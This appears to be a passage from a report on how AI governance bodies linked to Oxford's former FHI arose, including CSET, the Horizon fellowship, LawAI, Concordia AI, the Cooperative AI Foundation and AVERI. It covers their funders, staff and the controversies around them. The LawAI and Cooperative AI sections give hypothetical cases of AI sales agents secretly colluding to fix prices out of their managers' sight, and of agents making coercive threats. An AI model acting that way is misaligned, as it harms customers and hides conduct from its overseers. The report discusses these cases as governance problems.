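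The grant comes to about £1.1 million a year, close to the roughly £1 million that Open Philanthropy reported in 2017 as FHI's annual income. More importantly, Oxford accepted the grant less than a year after closing FHI. It came from FHI's largest donor and was for a subject that FHI had helped to establish at Oxford. This is strong evidence that the university as a whole did not object to the subject or the donor. It fits better with the view that the conflict was between FHI and the faculty that housed it.

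The Oxford Martin School's *Global Challenges, Groundbreaking Solutions* credits the Initiative with influence on debates at the UN and in the EU, Britain and the United States, and mentions affiliates with senior roles at the EU's AI Office and the UK's AI Safety Institute. Because those affiliates have other employers, their roles are better evidence of the Initiative's contacts than of its own work. Marta Ziosi's case is firmer evidence because she is a researcher at the Initiative itself. The AI Standards Hub lists her as a vice-chair of a working group for the EU's code of practice on general-purpose AI, which helps companies comply with European law.

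The Initiative also published *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), a report on unsolved problems in managing the risks of the most advanced AI systems. Ziosi is listed first among its 29 authors, who include Trager. The Initiative hosted a dialogue in New Delhi before India's 2026 AI summit and offers doctoral studentships in technical AI governance.

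### How the two universities housed the work

| | CSER | Leverhulme Centre | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Announced in 2012, first research team in 2015 | 2016 | Active by February 2024 |
| Founders | Price, Rees and Tallinn | Price, with Ó hÉigeartaigh's help on the proposal | Probably Trager and Osborne |
| First money | Donation from Tallinn | £10m from the Leverhulme Trust | Not known |
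| Position in 2026 | Part of Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity | Part of the same institute | Part of the Oxford Martin School |
| Tie to FHI | Strong staff link | Weak staff link | Probable founder link |

Oxford placed FHI in a faculty devoted to one discipline, although most of its researchers eventually came from other disciplines. Cambridge placed CSER in CRASSH, which supports interdisciplinary work. In November 2023, five months before FHI closed, Cambridge brought CSER, the Leverhulme Centre and a third centre together in the Institute for Technology and Humanity.

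CSER's founders were also better placed to win over their university. Price and Rees were prominent at Cambridge, and Price told Hebden that they had deliberately filled the advisory board with highly respected people to counter "any perception of flakiness". Stephen Hawking was one of them. Sandberg admitted that FHI had put too little effort into university politics. CSER has since begun to teach as well, which gives Cambridge a practical reason to keep it.

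Even so, Cambridge has not made CSER secure. The 2024 job notice for a director listed securing "longevity for the Centre within the University" as a task, and CSER advertised a teaching post for 2026 with only three years of funding. Ó hÉigeartaigh told Hebden it was a misconception that a university simply gives money to a centre with famous founders.

Oxford already had a suitable home for FHI in the Oxford Martin School. The School called itself FHI's "parent organisation" when it announced the Leverhulme grant in 2015, but the Faculty of Philosophy controlled the institute's hiring. Under its early director Ian Goldin, the School asked researchers how their work could change the world, which was much closer to FHI's interests than publishing in philosophy journals. FHI might have had fewer disputes there about whom it hired and what they studied, though its habit of ignoring routine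 rules would probably have caused trouble in any part of the university.

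## Washington: the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the Horizon Institute

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended $55 million for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a new think tank at Georgetown University in Washington. That was more than two and a half times the total of the grants it lists for FHI. CSET advises the US government on AI and other technologies that affect national security. One of its early researchers later co-founded the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which trains technical specialists and pays them to work in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. People who had worked at FHI helped build both organizations. But CSET drew most of its founding team from elsewhere, and Horizon's founder says he got the idea at CSET.

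### How CSET began

Georgetown University announced the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) on 28 February 2019. Muehlhauser (2019) welcomed it the same day in *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank*, writing for Open Philanthropy, where he had investigated its grant to CSET. According to Georgetown's *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence, Policy Comes to Georgetown*, CSET was in the university's Walsh School of Foreign Service, close to the officials it hoped to advise. In the same piece, CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, said that demand for AI policy analysis had grown much faster than supply, so CSET would focus on AI before taking up other technologies.

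The grant was to last five years, and Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* explains the reasoning. Open Philanthropy expected AI progress to bring more calls for government action, and it thought the results would depend on how well officials understood the subject. It also feared that people in national security cared too much about staying ahead of rival countries. A technological lead does not prevent accidents, and rushing to keep one may cause them. A lead also does not protect anyone from dangers that arise when several countries' systems interact, such as an arms race or a crisis in which each side wants to strike before it loses the chance.

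FHI's model of competing AI developers leads to a similar worry, but Open Philanthropy took the argument from *Technology Roulette*, a report Richard Danzig wrote for the Center for a New American Security. Danzig was a former navy secretary who later lectured for GovAI, and Open Philanthropy had paid for outreach about the report. Officials in Washington could therefore hear the case against racing from a former official, even if they were skeptical of Oxford philosophers.

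Open Philanthropy had doubts about the grant. It thought that useful advice might be impossible because so little was known about the risks of advanced AI, and that drawing attention to the subject might bring regulation too early. It also considered Matheny so important that it would have to reconsider its support if he left. He left for the White House in 2021. Open Philanthropy had given CSET another $8 million that January, and in August, after he left, it recommended $38.92 million more over three years.

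The three grants total $101.9 million, about five times what Open Philanthropy lists for FHI. The EA Forum's *Center for Security and Emerging Technology* reports that CSET had more than 50 full-time staff by July 2022. FHI had fewer even at its peak. The same page lists over $100 million in funding for CSET over the following five years, but that figure seems to be the total awarded since 2019 rather than the amount remaining.

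### Matheny and FHI

Matheny came to Georgetown after directing the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds risky research for the American intelligence agencies. He had also co-chaired the task force that wrote the federal government's 2016 plan for AI research, and he was a member of the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress created in 2018. Before his intelligence career, he had worked in global health for years. Open Philanthropy believed he shared its interest in doing as much good as possible for the money, and thought nobody else could match his combination of that interest and government experience.

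He was a research associate at FHI from 2009 to 2010, according to a short news item the institute published when he visited as IARPA's director. FHI also wrote that it had been advising IARPA on existential risk for some time.

It is plausible but unproven that Matheny's post at FHI was a paid job. FHI also gave the title of research associate to people employed by other institutions. *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023), which Congress published with a House hearing, and CSET's *Jason Matheny* both list Oxford University among the places he worked before IARPA. However, neither mentions FHI, and short biographies often use "worked" loosely.

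Even if FHI paid him, he spent at most two years there, nearly a decade before CSET opened. His later visit is more interesting because it means FHI had access to a senior intelligence official well before its governance programme existed or shortly after it began, but a visit and some advice are much less than founding a think tank.

### Toner, Zwetsloot and Flynn

When GovAI relaunched as a nonprofit, it named three people in its network who had also worked at CSET: Helen Toner, a member of its advisory board, and Remco Zwetsloot and Carrick Flynn, both affiliates. The three had different earlier ties to Oxford.

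| Person | Earlier tie to FHI or GovAI | Position at CSET |
|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | FHI research associate, 2009–2010, possibly unpaid | Founding director |
| Helen Toner | GovAI research affiliate, not on the staff | Director of strategy and plans |
| Remco Zwetsloot | Research assistant and member of the governance team | Research fellow, 2019–2022 |
| Carrick Flynn | FHI volunteer, then member of the governance team | Researcher |

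Toner's main tie was to the funder, Open Philanthropy, where she had been a senior research analyst and advised policymakers and grant-makers on AI. She then lived in Beijing and studied the Chinese AI industry as a GovAI affiliate, though she never belonged to the staff in Oxford. After that she joined the founding team of CSET, which follows China closely.

Zwetsloot's connection is stronger. His profile on The Org lists research assistant posts at Yale and Oxford between 2015 and 2018, then a job at OpenAI and three years at CSET. It does not name the groups he worked for, but by the end of 2018 he was publishing or speaking as a member of Dafoe's team. At CSET he led research on the AI workforce, including how the government could recruit more technical people.

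Sandberg places Flynn in FHI's governance programme by 2017. Flynn later moved to CSET, and in 2022 he ran for the US House of Representatives in Oregon. A political committee funded by Sam Bankman-Fried spent heavily to support him, but he lost the Democratic primary. Voters could consider the source of that money when deciding whether to support Flynn, but they have no such chance with the staff who advise politicians after an election. Horizon's donors have drawn criticism over their connection to such staff.

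These careers need to be set against the rest of CSET's founding team. Besides Matheny, Open Philanthropy's grant page profiles seven people:

- Dewey Murdick had worked at IARPA and the Department of Homeland Security.
- William Hannas had been the main analyst of Chinese science and technology at the CIA's open-source intelligence arm.
- Michael Sulmeyer had planned cyber policy at the Pentagon.
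- Jamie Baker had served on the National Security Council staff and as chief judge of the appeals court for the armed forces.
- Ben Buchanan was a Georgetown scholar of cybersecurity and statecraft.
- Tessa Baker had been a consultant to several government bodies, including the Joint Staff.
- Toner is the only one of the seven whose profile mentions FHI or GovAI.

The list is incomplete, since it omits Zwetsloot, who was also on the team that launched the centre. Even so, people with backgrounds in government security dominated it.

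CSET therefore has a definite link to FHI through two of its staff, Zwetsloot and Flynn, and a possible one through its founder, Matheny. It would probably have existed without FHI. Open Philanthropy wanted better advice for American officials and had the money to pay for it, Matheny had earned those officials' trust at IARPA, and Georgetown already had the contacts. FHI may have deepened Matheny's concern about catastrophic risks, which was one of Open Philanthropy's reasons for backing him, but neither he nor Open Philanthropy has credited FHI with this in print. Without FHI, CSET would have had to find a few of its early researchers elsewhere, which seems manageable for a centre that soon employed more than 50 people.

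### From hiring at CSET to a fellowship

Horizon began with a hiring problem at CSET. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), Zwetsloot recalls that while recruiting there in 2019 he met many people who knew the technology well but had no policy experience. Hiring them was risky, and it was often easier to hire someone who knew policy and teach them the basics of AI. He tried to advise the technical candidates he could not hire, but found very few programmes to send them to.

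Zwetsloot knew Open Philanthropy as CSET's main funder, and it agreed to try out a fellowship. He had no charity and had never run one, so Open Philanthropy incubated the project and provided almost $3 million for the first class of fellows in 2022. Horizon became a separate nonprofit that year. Zwetsloot is its co-founder and executive director, and Cause IQ, a database of American nonprofits, lists Joan Gass as founder and managing director.

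The people around Horizon came from more than one political camp. Cause IQ also lists Michael Kratsios, the US government's chief technology officer in Donald Trump's first administration, as a board member. Matheny once sat on Horizon's advisory board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

### How a fellow reaches a government office

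Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) reproduces Horizon's terms for the 2027 fellowship. It takes almost a year to get from an application to a desk in Washington:

1. *Selection.* Candidates had to apply by 30 August 2026. They answer written questions, give interviews and references, and take a short paid work test. Horizon looks for knowledge of a technology and does not require policy experience. It planned to make most offers by the end of November.
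2. *Training.* From January to March 2027, fellows study part-time and online while keeping their existing jobs. They learn how the federal government works and how to write memos for officials, and then spend a weekend in Washington meeting people who work in technology policy.
3. *Matching.* In April and May, fellows choose which offices or think tanks to approach. Horizon introduces them, comments on their applications and helps them to prepare for interviews. The host decides whether to take them. Nearly all fellows find a place, and most receive several offers.
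4. *Placement.* Fellows usually start in the summer. Horizon pays them, but the host supervises them and decides what they do.

Applicants choose a track for the executive branch, Congress or think tanks. Junior fellows, who typically have less than three years of experience, can go only to think tanks. They serve for six months at an annual rate of $78,000. Ordinary fellows earn $130,000 and senior fellows at least $190,000 for a renewable one-year term. All fellows also receive $17,000 in place of benefits and $3,000 for professional development. Ordinary fellows earned $105,000 in 2023, when Zwetsloot said he did not want to pay so much that he attracted people who would later refuse a government salary.

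Horizon has placed more than 80 fellows since 2022, according to its early 2026 job advertisement, *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)*. Past fellows have worked at the Departments of Commerce and State, the Senate Commerce Committee and think tanks such as the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Under the 2027 terms, ten ordinary fellows cost about $1.5 million a year, excluding Horizon's own staff costs.

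Horizon has also added faster and shorter programs. Its AI Rapid Response Fellowship places people with policy experience in executive branch offices as soon as possible. Harvard's *AI Innovation & Security Policy Workshop* (2026) advertised a three-day event in Washington that August for people considering careers in AI policy. Horizon ran the event with another think tank, the Foundation for American Innovation.

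Horizon says that over 90% of its former fellows have moved into full-time policy or government jobs. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which recommended the institute to donors when it had placed just over 50 people, put the figure at 100%. Founders Pledge also interviewed several fellows, who all felt that Horizon had affected their decision to enter public service. Both figures have the same weakness as GovAI's placement rate, since nobody has compared the fellows with similar applicants whom Horizon rejected.

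Congress needs help with AI. Irwin (2026), in *Is a new job in Rep. Moran’s office a sign…*, found that apparently no member of the House directly employed anyone to work only on AI. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, was about to recruit the first such staffer. In most offices, one staffer handles AI along with several other subjects, and the technical knowledge comes from committee staff. A free specialist is therefore attractive to these offices.

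### Who pays for Horizon

Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* collects grants to Horizon from American tax filings for 2022 to 2024. They come to $30.1 million.

| Source named in the filings | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures | $11.8m | 39% |
| National Philanthropic Trust | $7.5m | 25% |
| Silicon Valley Community Foundation | $6.5m | 21% |
| Vanguard Charitable | $3.4m | 11% |
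| Seven others | $0.9m | 3% |

Good Ventures is Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's foundation. The next three sources are charities that manage donor-advised funds. A donor pays money into an account at one of these charities, takes the tax deduction, and later recommends where the money should go. The filing then names the charity but not the donor.

About 58% of the money therefore came from people whom the filings do not identify. They may be a varied group, since Zwetsloot intended from the start for Open Philanthropy to be one of several funders, and the Chronicle names the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund among the others. But some of the unidentified money could also have come from Moskovitz and Tuna, so the filings give only a minimum for their share of Horizon's income. If the whole Silicon Valley Community Foundation grant came from them, for example, their share would be about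 61%.

### The dispute over donor-funded staff

In October 2023 Politico published Brendan Bordelon's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy was paying, through Horizon, for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were helping the Senate majority leader prepare AI legislation, each had a Horizon fellow for AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed requiring companies to have a licence to develop advanced AI, also had a Horizon fellow, who had come directly from OpenAI.

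The arrangement is legal under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which Bordelon cites and which allows nonprofits to cover the salaries of fellows in government. The critics he cites objected to the donor's interest in the outcome. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has policy interests. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought paying through Horizon made the money's origin harder to see and called for full disclosure.

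Other critics cared more about the effect on legislation. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that attention to human extinction would distract lawmakers from problems that AI systems already cause, such as bias, misinformation and loss of privacy. She also expected licensing to protect the few companies that could afford to comply. Moskovitz had invested in one of these companies, Anthropic, whose board included Muehlhauser, the Open Philanthropy officer behind the CSET grant.

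Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, denied any financial motive. He said that Muehlhauser held no financial interest in Anthropic and that rules aimed at the most advanced models would burden the large companies but not smaller developers. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from his investment into philanthropy. These answers weaken the charge of self-enrichment, but Stretton's principle also covers policy interests, and a donor can want a particular law without seeking to profit from it.

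In reply, Zwetsloot told Bordelon that the fellowship does not pursue particular policies, screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks or direct anyone to a particular congressional office. He told the Chronicle that Horizon refuses money from donors who seem to want specific policy outcomes. He and Levine both pointed out that other groups, including TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science, also fund technical fellows in Congress. Zwetsloot hoped that the government would one day employ enough experts of its own to make such programmes unnecessary. He did not answer when Bordelon asked what share of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy.

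Some evidence counts against his account of the selection process, though it dates from the incubation period. Bordelon found an Open Philanthropy document, last updated in August 2022, stating that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks. It also welcomed ideological diversity and did not require any particular worldview. Horizon's later web page no longer mentioned the shared interest.

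There is less evidence that fellows steered policy. The Washington Examiner returned to the subject after August 2025 and focused on export controls, the limits on selling advanced computer chips to China that many effective altruists support. Horizon's own profiles of two fellows mentioned work on export controls. Senator Jim Banks, who had hosted a fellow, introduced a bill to give American buyers priority for the best chips. His office did not answer the newspaper's question about whether the fellow had helped shape the bill. Many people concerned with national security also favour export controls, so Banks could easily have reached this position on his own. The Washington Examiner also counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and a source close to Horizon said that some fellows were sceptical of effective altruism.

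Some people who worry most about AI have the opposite complaint. A contributor to an online discussion, *Horizon Institute for Public Service is not x-risk-pilled*, warned supporters that most people at Horizon do not prioritize existential risk, and another participant believed that some fellows were working against efforts to reduce it. The evidence is mostly hearsay. The original contributor relied on conversations and later added that others had had different experiences, and one person who agreed called their own evidence weak. Still, this complaint would be surprising if Horizon reliably chose fellows who shared its first funder's beliefs.

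But a donor can influence government without choosing people for their opinions. Horizon's fellows mostly specialize in AI and biotechnology, two fields in which Open Philanthropy has long tried to reduce catastrophic risks. A senator who can get an AI expert for free but must pay for a housing expert will probably do more about AI. Horizon's rules let the host decide what to do about AI, but they do not offset this difference in cost.

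Whether that is a bad arrangement depends on who would otherwise advise the office. If the alternative is a company lobbyist, a fellow who works under the senator's own staff is easier to supervise and may be less biased. The best protection would be for Congress to pay its own specialists. Until it does, Skaggs's demand for disclosure is easy to meet, and disclosure would be most useful for the money that reaches Horizon through donor-advised funds.

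### Horizon's tie to FHI

Horizon is linked to FHI through its founder, Zwetsloot, who worked on Dafoe's team before he started it. But CSET influenced Horizon more directly, since Zwetsloot discovered the hiring problem there and met his first funder through it. His interest in AI may even have begun at Yale, where Dafoe had his first group.

Horizon might not exist if Zwetsloot had gone into another field, but a similar fellowship probably would. TechCongress and others were placing technologists in Congress, and Open Philanthropy wanted more AI expertise in government and was willing to pay for it.

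## Smaller institutes: the Institute for Law and AI, Concordia AI, the Cooperative AI Foundation and AVERI

CSET and Horizon cover almost any part of AI policy that matters in Washington, while four smaller organizations each chose a narrower task. The Institute for Law and AI studies how law should apply to advanced AI, and Concordia AI connects Chinese and Western researchers. The Cooperative AI Foundation funds research on how AI systems can cooperate. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) wants outsiders to audit AI companies. People with ties to FHI or GovAI hold prominent positions at all four, but at each of the first two, the best-known of them was a GovAI affiliate while employed elsewhere.

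### The Institute for Law and AI

The Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) began as the Legal Priorities Project. Christoph Winter, who teaches law and AI at Cambridge, founded it and still directs it. In LawAI's *Annual Report 2025*, he writes that the institute is entering its eighth year and mentions "early discussions in 2019". He seems to count from those discussions, so the project may not have had staff or money until later. LawAI does not name its donors in the report, and its first funder is not known.

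LawAI gives only Winter the title of founder. Cullen O'Keefe, its director of research, was the lead author of GovAI's windfall clause proposal, and GovAI still lists him as an affiliate. He heads LawAI's Legal Frontiers team, which tries to prepare legal ideas for problems that its members expect more capable AI to cause.

The team's main idea is law-following AI, which O'Keefe, Winter and two co-authors set out in the Fordham Law Review. LawAI's researchers propose that developers build agents that refuse to break the law, instead of relying only on punishing a human afterwards. For example, suppose a company tells an AI sales agent to raise profits, and the agent finds that it could agree with competitors' agents to keep prices high. This would be illegal if people did it, but the managers might never learn of the agreement, and a court might struggle to decide who intended it.

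Winter recommended this to a committee of the European Parliament in July 2025. He argued that laws reflect a society's collective decisions better than a company's chosen values do, that legislatures can change them, and that agents not bound by law would obey any order. But the proposal offers more protection against crime than against legal abuses of power by a government that controls the law. Alan Rozenshtein, a visiting fellow at LawAI, has warned that AI could remove the human limits on a US president's power, because the president would no longer depend on officials who may delay or refuse an order. If the courts accepted such orders as lawful, a law-following agent would carry them out.

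Henry Thompson, an economist and former LawAI fellow, studied what happens when an agent does have bad goals. In his simple model, ordinary constraints such as a limited budget and the threat of government sanctions can still make it behave normally. He concludes that good institutions can partly replace technical alignment, which would support Dafoe's 2018 claim that the right institutions might be nearly sufficient. But the model depends on the constraints holding, which people who worry about superhuman AI doubt.

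Matthijs Maas, once a member of Dafoe's team, is now a senior research fellow at LawAI. He and Tobi Olasunkanmi have extended the idea to treaties. Two governments that distrust each other could each use AI agents that refuse to violate a treaty, which would make it partly self-enforcing. Each government would still need a way to check that the other's agents had this restriction.

LawAI continues a line of research that O'Keefe pursued with GovAI. The windfall clause was a promise that companies would make before advanced AI arrived and have to keep afterwards, and treaty-following agents are one possible way to ensure that such promises are kept. It is less clear that O'Keefe got the subject from GovAI, because he was also working at OpenAI and his legal training would have led him to such questions.

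Much of LawAI's other work responds to current legislation. Winter advised the EU's AI Office on the safety and security chapter of its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. In the United States, LawAI briefed congressional staff on a proposal to stop states from regulating AI. Its lawyers thought the proposal might violate the Byrd Rule, which restricts what the Senate can include in a budget bill. LawAI's theme for 2026 is "radical optionality". The institute's researchers think governments could do harm by regulating too early or too late, so they recommend steps that keep choices open, such as a plan for bringing technical experts into government quickly during a national security crisis.

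LawAI's full-time staff grew from 20 to 28 in 2025, and it spent $5.1 million, about 71% of it on staff. Applications for its research fellowships rose 9.5-fold, from 638 to 6,089, partly because of a new winter fellowship. The summer fellowship alone drew 4,971 applications, about 7.8 times the total for 2024. The caution about GovAI's similar jump a year earlier applies here too. The careers of former trainees are better evidence of LawAI's influence. Two of its former research scholars joined the EU's AI Office in 2025, and three more alumni had accepted jobs there or were due to start in 2026.

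Maas links LawAI's staff to FHI, although he may have joined LawAI well after it began. O'Keefe's affiliation alone would not be enough to establish a link. LawAI and GovAI are closer today than their origins suggest, since Robert Trager and Jonas Freund sit on LawAI's board and also work for GovAI. This overlap helps explain how the two organizations' research stays connected, but it explains little about why Winter founded LawAI.

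### Concordia AI

Brian Tse, the founder and chief executive of Concordia AI in Beijing, was an investment banker at J.P. Morgan before he turned to AI, according to SCAI's *Brian TSE* (2025), a biography from a conference in Singapore. In The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *Chinese AI*, Tse says he first worked on AI at Tsinghua University in Beijing, when DeepMind's AlphaGo was defeating the world's best players of the board game Go. He says he became curious about how people should govern such technology, which led him to Britain and a position as a GovAI policy affiliate.

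Around 2019 Tse also advised OpenAI on the social effects of its early language models and on how to release them. He then returned to Beijing, where he helped the Beijing Academy of AI write ethical principles. He founded Concordia at about the same time, though he doesn't give the year. In its profile *Brian Tse*, GovAI calls the organization Concordia Consulting and notes that Tse wrote the Chinese version of OpenAI's charter, its statement of principles.

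Concordia's first source of money is not known. As a social enterprise, it can earn income as well as accept support, and it has disclosed consulting fees from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. Western donors cannot fund a group in Beijing as easily as one in Oxford. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) explains that China requires foreign nonprofits either to register an office or to work through a Chinese partner, whose bank account must handle the money for temporary projects. The rules allow Western support, but they make it less likely that a large foreign grant created Concordia, as Open Philanthropy's grant did CSET.

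Concordia advises government bodies and takes part in the committees that write China's national AI standards. It helps Chinese AI developers set up safety procedures, and it worked with the Shanghai AI Lab to write a framework for managing severe risks from general-purpose models. It also arranges meetings between Chinese and foreign experts and publishes research in English about AI safety in China.

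As part of that research, Concordia tests AI models. It evaluated more than 20 across seven areas of risk for a technical report, and it now publishes regular results on a public monitoring platform. According to the newsletter *AI Safety in China*, its results for early 2026 showed better safeguards against misuse but no progress in preventing loss of control. After Concordia updated the platform in July, its measures of risk were several times higher, and multiple models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia also tracks Chinese research on the safety of the most advanced AI. It counted 57 papers in April 2026, compared with about 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes. Of the 28 main research groups it identified, 20 were at universities.

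In October 2026 a Concordia delegation visited OpenAI in San Francisco to brief its staff on China's approach to AI safety. The delegation also met with technology companies in New York and Washington, according to Politico's account of the trip, which Maxwell (2026) summarizes in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks*. Kwan Yee Ng, who oversees Concordia's international work, said the Americans particularly wanted to know whether China would consider slowing AI development if the United States did the same. Google DeepMind has joined discussions that Concordia hosted.

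That question also underlies FHI's model of an AI race. The podcast's host said that people in American AI circles often assume China will never slow down. If they are wrong, a group that can explain what Chinese researchers and officials think may remove one reason to hurry. At FHI, Jeffrey Ding had tried to correct similar mistakes by translating and analysing Chinese documents. Concordia can also bring the two sides together in person, as the Safe AI Forum does.

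However, researchers who worry about safety may have little say over what their governments or employers do. Concordia also has reasons to be tactful about China, because it advises Chinese government bodies and accepts fees from Chinese companies. Its published tests include unfavourable findings, which reduces this concern somewhat, but they cover how AI models behave, not whether the Chinese government would keep an agreement.

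Concordia has a stronger tie to FHI through Ng than through Tse. Ng was a research fellow at FHI before working at Peking University and then Concordia, according to Bush China Foundation's *Kwan Yee Ng*. She also helped write the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, which 30 countries supported, according to Oxford AIGI's *Kwan Yee Ng*. It is not clear when she joined Concordia or how much she shaped it.

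Tse, by contrast, was only an affiliate of GovAI, and by his own account he was interested in AI governance before he joined. GovAI may still have given him useful contacts. He presented his research at DeepMind during that period. A founder's contacts matter more to an organization that introduces people to one another than to a research institute.

### The Cooperative AI Foundation

The Cooperative AI Foundation is concerned with a problem that can arise even when every AI system does what its owner wants. Suppose two companies would gain $100 by working together, and each sends an AI agent to negotiate how to divide it. If both agents are flexible, each company gets $50. But an agent could irrevocably commit to rejecting anything below $60. If only one agent does this, its company gets $60, because the other company is better off accepting $40 than walking away. If both do it at once,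 no division satisfies both, and the companies get nothing.

Neither agent can eliminate this risk by reasoning harder. If they think alike and cannot see each other's choice in advance, each will settle on making the ultimatum 20% of the time, because neither can then gain by changing its rate. In 4% of negotiations, both make the ultimatum and the deal fails. With greedier ultimatums of $70, each would make one 40% of the time and 16% of deals would fail. AI systems advising two armies in a crisis could face the same kind of choice, and failure there could do far more harm than a lost business deal.

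The agents might avoid the failure if each could inspect the other's instructions. An agent could then insist on $60 but settle for $50 if its opponent had the same rule. People can rarely offer this kind of proof of what they will do. Software might be able to, but an agent would need to know that its opponent would really follow the instructions it had inspected.

Allan Dafoe and several co-authors argued for research on such problems in *Cooperative AI: Machines must learn to find common ground*, a commentary published in Nature on 4 May 2021, when GovAI was still part of FHI. They also announced the Cooperative AI Foundation there. According to the foundation's launch page, the Center on Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit now called Macroscopic Ventures, had promised it $15 million. The nonprofit must have made that decision before the commentary appeared.

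The launch page lists five prospective trustees: Dafoe, Eric Horvitz (Microsoft's chief scientific officer), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, Dario Amodei of the AI company Anthropic, and Ruairi Donnelly.

The Cooperative AI Foundation spends its money mainly on other people's research. Its first major grant was $500,000 for a laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, where the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer studies game theory (the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose) for AI agents. According to the foundation's *Announcements* page, the Center on Emerging Risk Research would give the laboratory another $3 million directly. The foundation has since given $213,707 for work at Harvard on how AI could help in humanitarian negotiations.

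Much of the foundation's purpose comes from existing problems. According to *Cooperative AI Foundation*, an entry on the nonprofit jobs site Idealist, the foundation sees climate change, nuclear war and pandemics as largely failures of cooperation, which AI may help to solve or make worse.

Making agents better at cooperating can harm others. The sales agents in the earlier example cooperated to keep prices high, at their customers' expense. The ability to make believable promises also lets an agent make believable threats. The foundation has funded Sophia Hatz, a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University, to work on measuring AI's ability to coerce others. Her project addresses the problem that some of the same abilities help AI systems cooperate.

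The foundation has a stronger founder link to FHI than most, through Dafoe. He helped start it while his team was part of the institute, and its subject was close to his work there. FHI's race model describes a failure of cooperation between AI developers, and Dafoe had studied similar failures between states before he came to Oxford. The foundation instead asked how the AI systems themselves could cooperate. It is not a spin-out, because no team moved to it from FHI and it also relied on decades of game theory developed independently of FHI.

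The Swiss nonprofit that funded the Cooperative AI Foundation also supported GovAI, which thanked it for its financial support when GovAI relaunched as a nonprofit. The two organizations shared a founder and a funder in 2021, and either could explain some of their similarity. Open Philanthropy, FHI's largest donor, did not provide the foundation's initial $15 million. The foundation and GovAI are still connected through Lewis Hammond, who is the foundation's research director and a GovAI affiliate.

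### AVERI

Miles Brundage worked at a US government energy research agency and at FHI before joining OpenAI, where he led policy research and later the AGI readiness team. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. *Miles Brundage*, a profile from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, gives no dates for these jobs, but he was at FHI when he led the malicious-use report of February 2018 and was working at OpenAI by 2019.

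Brundage co-founded AVERI in 2025 and announced it on 15 January 2026, as Fortune (2026) reported. It aims to make outside audits of the leading AI developers effective and universal. A company may report that its newest model is unlikely to help anyone build a biological weapon, but outsiders usually can't tell whether its tests were demanding enough or whether it tested the version it later released. An auditor with secure access to internal records could check both.

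Such an audit has to protect confidential information without asking the public to take the auditor's word for everything. Brundage's colleague Sean McGregor has developed BenchRisk, a method for judging how reliable a set of AI tests is. Brundage explains in *The Launch of AVERI* that an auditor could apply it to a company's private tests and report on their quality without publishing the questions.

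AVERI plans to run a few trial audits, develop standards and persuade governments, insurers and business customers to demand audits, but not to become a large auditing firm. It worked with a group of AI evaluators to write a first standard, which Brundage calls a "bronze standard" that needs a more ambitious successor. He also wants a body to supervise the auditors, like the one the United States created for accounting after the Enron fraud. Without it, he fears, rising demand could produce many poor audits rushed out for profit. In *Scaling Laws*, a 2026 podcast interview with Rozenshtein, he discussed part of his case for independent auditors, the weaknesses of recent AI laws in California and New York.

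AVERI had raised $7.5 million by its launch and wanted $13 million to pay for a staff of 14, according to The Decoder. Brundage lists these supporters:

- the organizations Halcyon Futures, Fathom, Coefficient Giving, the Good Forever Foundation, the AI Underwriting Company and Sympatico Ventures
- the investor Geoff Ralston and another individual donor, Craig Falls
- several current and former employees of leading AI companies, none of them executives

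No donor provides most of AVERI's money, so it doesn't depend on one funder, but some supporters have a stake in AI auditing. One of them, the AI Underwriting Company, could benefit if insurers consider audits when they set prices, as AVERI wants them to. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have also offered free use of their models. AVERI needs access to the models to develop its methods, but it should have clear rules for accepting free access from companies it wants others to audit.

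OpenAI explains AVERI's origins better than FHI does. Brundage told Fortune he had learned at OpenAI that companies were working out their own safety norms and nobody was forcing them to involve outside experts. In his launch post, he writes that he hopes AVERI will benefit from his practical experience at OpenAI, but he does not mention FHI. He traces the idea of outside audits to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a 2020 report led by OpenAI researchers. The headline of *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* describes AVERI's founders as OpenAI alumni.

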